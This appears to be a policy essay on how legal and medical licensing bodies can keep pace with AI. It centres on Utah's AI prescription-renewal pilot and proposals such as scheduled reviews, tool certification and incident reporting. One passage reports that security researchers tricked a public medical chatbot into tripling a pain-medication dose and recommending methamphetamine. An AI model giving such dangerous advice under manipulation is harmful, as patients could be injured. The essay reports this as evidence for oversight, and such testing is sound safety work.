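Waiting also has benefits. Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the dilemma that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, and hard to change once the harm is clear. A detailed rule written in 2023 would have addressed chatbots inventing court cases and probably ignored AI agents.

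The claim that professional bodies can't speed up is the weakest part of the argument. Much of the delay comes from drafting and from waiting for meetings. The Colorado Supreme Court's committee on conduct rules meets roughly every three months, according to the court's *Agenda* (2026). A proposal about volunteer lawyers at free legal clinics went before the committee in January and April and was back on the agenda in July. A small group that met monthly could consult just as widely on AI and finish sooner.

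Self-interest is a more serious problem. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licensing lets an occupation keep out competitors and raise its own pay. The US Supreme Court addressed this risk in 2015, after North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the trade is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

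If self-interest drives the rules on AI, we would expect professional bodies to be reluctant to burden their members and quick to shut out AI that competes with them. There is some evidence of both. California's committee relaxed its draft after the first round of comments. The American Medical Association's *Resolution 1* (2026), a proposal to its delegates, called for model legislation to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The Texas Medical Association also opposes AI as an independent diagnostic or prescribing tool, according to its article *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

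These positions may also be right. The relaxed California draft is more practical than the original, and doctors know a lot about how prescriptions can go wrong. One way to tell a safety objection from a protectionist one is to ask what evidence would resolve it. Some experts, including Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, would accept AI prescribing if it met rigorous standards like those for human doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A permanent ban on licensing AI, by contrast, would apply even to a system that made fewer errors than doctors.

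### Do general duties need an update?

The usual reply to the pacing problem is that general duties don't go out of date. California's ethics committee took this view in May. Mohebbi and Brewer reported that the committee thinks further rule changes may become necessary, but that reminders of existing duties are enough until AI raises issues the current rules don't adequately address.

This reply is mostly right about agents. California's guidance applies the old duty of competence to them, with sensible results. Attorneys must not let an agent give legal advice or file pleadings without "meaningful attorney supervision and review". They should also reassess AI systems periodically, because updates can change how they behave. The guidance covers "any current or future computational system" that generates outputs, recommendations or actions, so a new kind of product won't fall outside it.

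In June, Rhode Island's supreme court issued interim guidelines that apply lawyers' existing duties to website chatbots. Under the guidelines, which are reprinted in the Colorado Supreme Court agenda, a law firm whose chatbot talks to prospective clients owes them the same duties as if a lawyer had met them in person.

What counts as "meaningful" review changes as agents do more. A professional can realistically read everything an agent writes when it drafts one letter, but not when it handles a month of correspondence. A professional body can therefore keep the duty of meaningful review unchanged for decades, provided it updates the checking methods every few months.

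A professional's duty of competence does not apply when a company's software advises tenants or renews prescriptions by itself, because no professional is there to owe it. Licensing bodies can sometimes call such a service unauthorised practice and try to stop it, but this power does not let them set a standard for doing it well. In Utah, the state took away the medical board's power to stop such a service.

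### Utah's AI prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah residents began renewing prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI chatbot. The law limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but the state's "regulatory sandbox" programme lets officials waive laws for promising AI companies. The federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

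According to ABC News, the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send the renewal to a local pharmacy, or pass a difficult request to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service. In the first phase, doctors review every renewal. In July, the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversee the programme.

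The head of Utah's medical licensing board learned about the state's AI prescription renewal pilot from the news. On 20 April the board's 11 doctors asked the state to "immediately suspend" it, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*. They warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years without seeing a doctor. The state had already granted a second company, Legion Health, a waiver to renew psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. In late July the state was still going ahead with the pilot.

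Utah officials argue that the service will save patients time and money, especially in rural areas with few doctors. They also cited Doctronic's finding that its AI agreed with human doctors more than 99% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety because most renewals are routine. If doctors approve 98% of them, a program that approved everything would agree with doctors 98% of the time and catch none of the dangerous ones. A better measure is how often the AI renews a medicine that a doctor would have stopped or changed.

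Security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The same tricks may not work on the company's Utah service, which has some separate safeguards.

In a letter sent on 30 July and published by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 11 organisations urged the FSMB to oppose such systems. They wanted a licensed clinician to review each patient's circumstances, and they wanted records that would let a board investigate what the AI recommended and how the clinician responded. The signatories include health advocates, social workers and a union, so the objection does not come only from doctors.

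The letter also argues that technology officials should defer to medical boards on questions of medical practice and patient safety. This is persuasive for deciding which medicines are safe to renew without an examination. But a medical board is more likely to hear from a patient harmed by a bad prescription than from one who ran out of medicine because no appointment was available. A better arrangement would put doctors on the body that oversees the pilot and let the medical board pause renewals of a particular drug for stated safety reasons. The pilot could then continue to produce evidence on the other drugs.

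The Federation of State Medical Boards has set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for its members, especially for AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. The workgroup will also study regulatory sandboxes. The federation's announcement gave no deadline. State boards must then decide whether to adopt what the workgroup produces, and most had not put AI on a meeting agenda by August 2026. Meanwhile, Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

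### Who else sets the terms

Professional bodies share control over AI with several other groups, some of which can act much faster.

| Who | How fast they can act | Whom they can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Months or years | Companies as well as professionals | Slow to correct details that age |
| Courts | At once, in a case before them | The parties and their lawyers, or everyone who files if the court makes a rule | See only the errors that reach them |
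| Hospitals and firms | Days or weeks | Their own staff | Benefit from the time AI saves |
| Liability insurers | Usually at yearly renewal | Policyholders | Learn from claims that arrive late |
| Tool makers | One software update | Every user | Earn more when people use AI more |

Hospitals can set much more specific rules than a medical board. *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes an eight-step AMA toolkit that advises them to define permitted and prohibited uses and set training requirements. A hospital could forbid unsupervised AI prescription renewals, then allow them for one low-risk drug a month later. It could also cut the time doctors have for checking, so a licensing body still needs to set a minimum.

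Tool makers have the most direct control. A developer could stop a legal research product from exporting a brief until the software has looked up every citation, which would reach careless lawyers who never read ethics opinions. But the developer could also remove the check in the next update if customers found it annoying. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said of regulation that "we try not to get too deep into the weeds". A licensing body cannot make a company like that listen, but a legislature or the FDA can.

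The American Medical Association (AMA) wants more federal involvement, and its *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for oversight based on risk. Federal review makes sense for software that prescribes, since a doctor can't test it on thousands of patients before using it. Medical boards would still have to address questions that federal review wouldn't settle, such as how carefully a doctor should read an AI-drafted note.

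The final step in the argument against self-regulation doesn't follow, because no outside body is clearly better than professional bodies at everything. Legislatures are better placed to regulate companies, while professional bodies are better placed to regulate the people they license.

### Faster ways to update a rule

The simplest remedy is to schedule reviews. SB 574 requires California's Judicial Council to publicly revisit its standard on judges' use of AI as the technology develops, according to GovBuddy, but the provisions for attorneys contain no such requirement. Rhode Island's court called its guidelines "interim" and made them open to ongoing revision, but set no review date. A fixed date is safer because a busy committee can postpone an open-ended review indefinitely.

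Six-monthly reviews would work best for guidance on checking methods. At METR's rate, the length of task that AI can manage would grow about threefold between reviews, compared with 100-fold over two years. The binding duty could stay the same, so professionals wouldn't risk their licences by missing a recent change. The body would also have to publish a short list of changes, since few lawyers will reread 96 pages twice a year.

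Another option is to certify tools. An independent laboratory could test a legal research product on questions with known answers and publish its error rate, which would help solo lawyers who can't run such tests themselves. But a certificate applies to one version, and a newer model can be worse, as Liu and colleagues found with ChatGPT's citations. The laboratory would need to rerun the test after every major update, and the certificate should lapse if the developer doesn't submit the new version. Lawyers would still have to check what a certified tool produces.

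Sandboxes are quicker, because officials can waive a rule for one company without rewriting it for everyone, but they can be expensive to run well. Utah also has a sandbox for legal services, with its own office, monthly committee meetings and an outside evaluation that continues through 2027. A working draft in the Colorado Supreme Court agenda reports that participation fell from 39 organisations in 2022 to about 11 in late 2025, though the draft comes from a law firm founder who was arguing for a different reform. Smaller states still have reason to worry about the cost, and a sandbox without a proper evaluation would lose its main purpose.

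Shared incident reporting would probably help most with agents, because nobody yet knows all the ways they fail. Professionals and companies could report errors and near misses in confidence to one national body for each profession, as engineers report structural safety concerns to CROSS. If three hospitals reported that an agent had renewed a drug after a doctor stopped it, the body could warn every other hospital within days, without waiting years for a disciplinary case. Companies have little reason to report their own failures voluntarily, but a state that waives its laws for them can make reporting a condition of the waiver. Utah could require Doctronic to report every renewal that a doctor later reverses, which would also help measure how often the AI makes mistakes that its 99% agreement rate doesn't capture.
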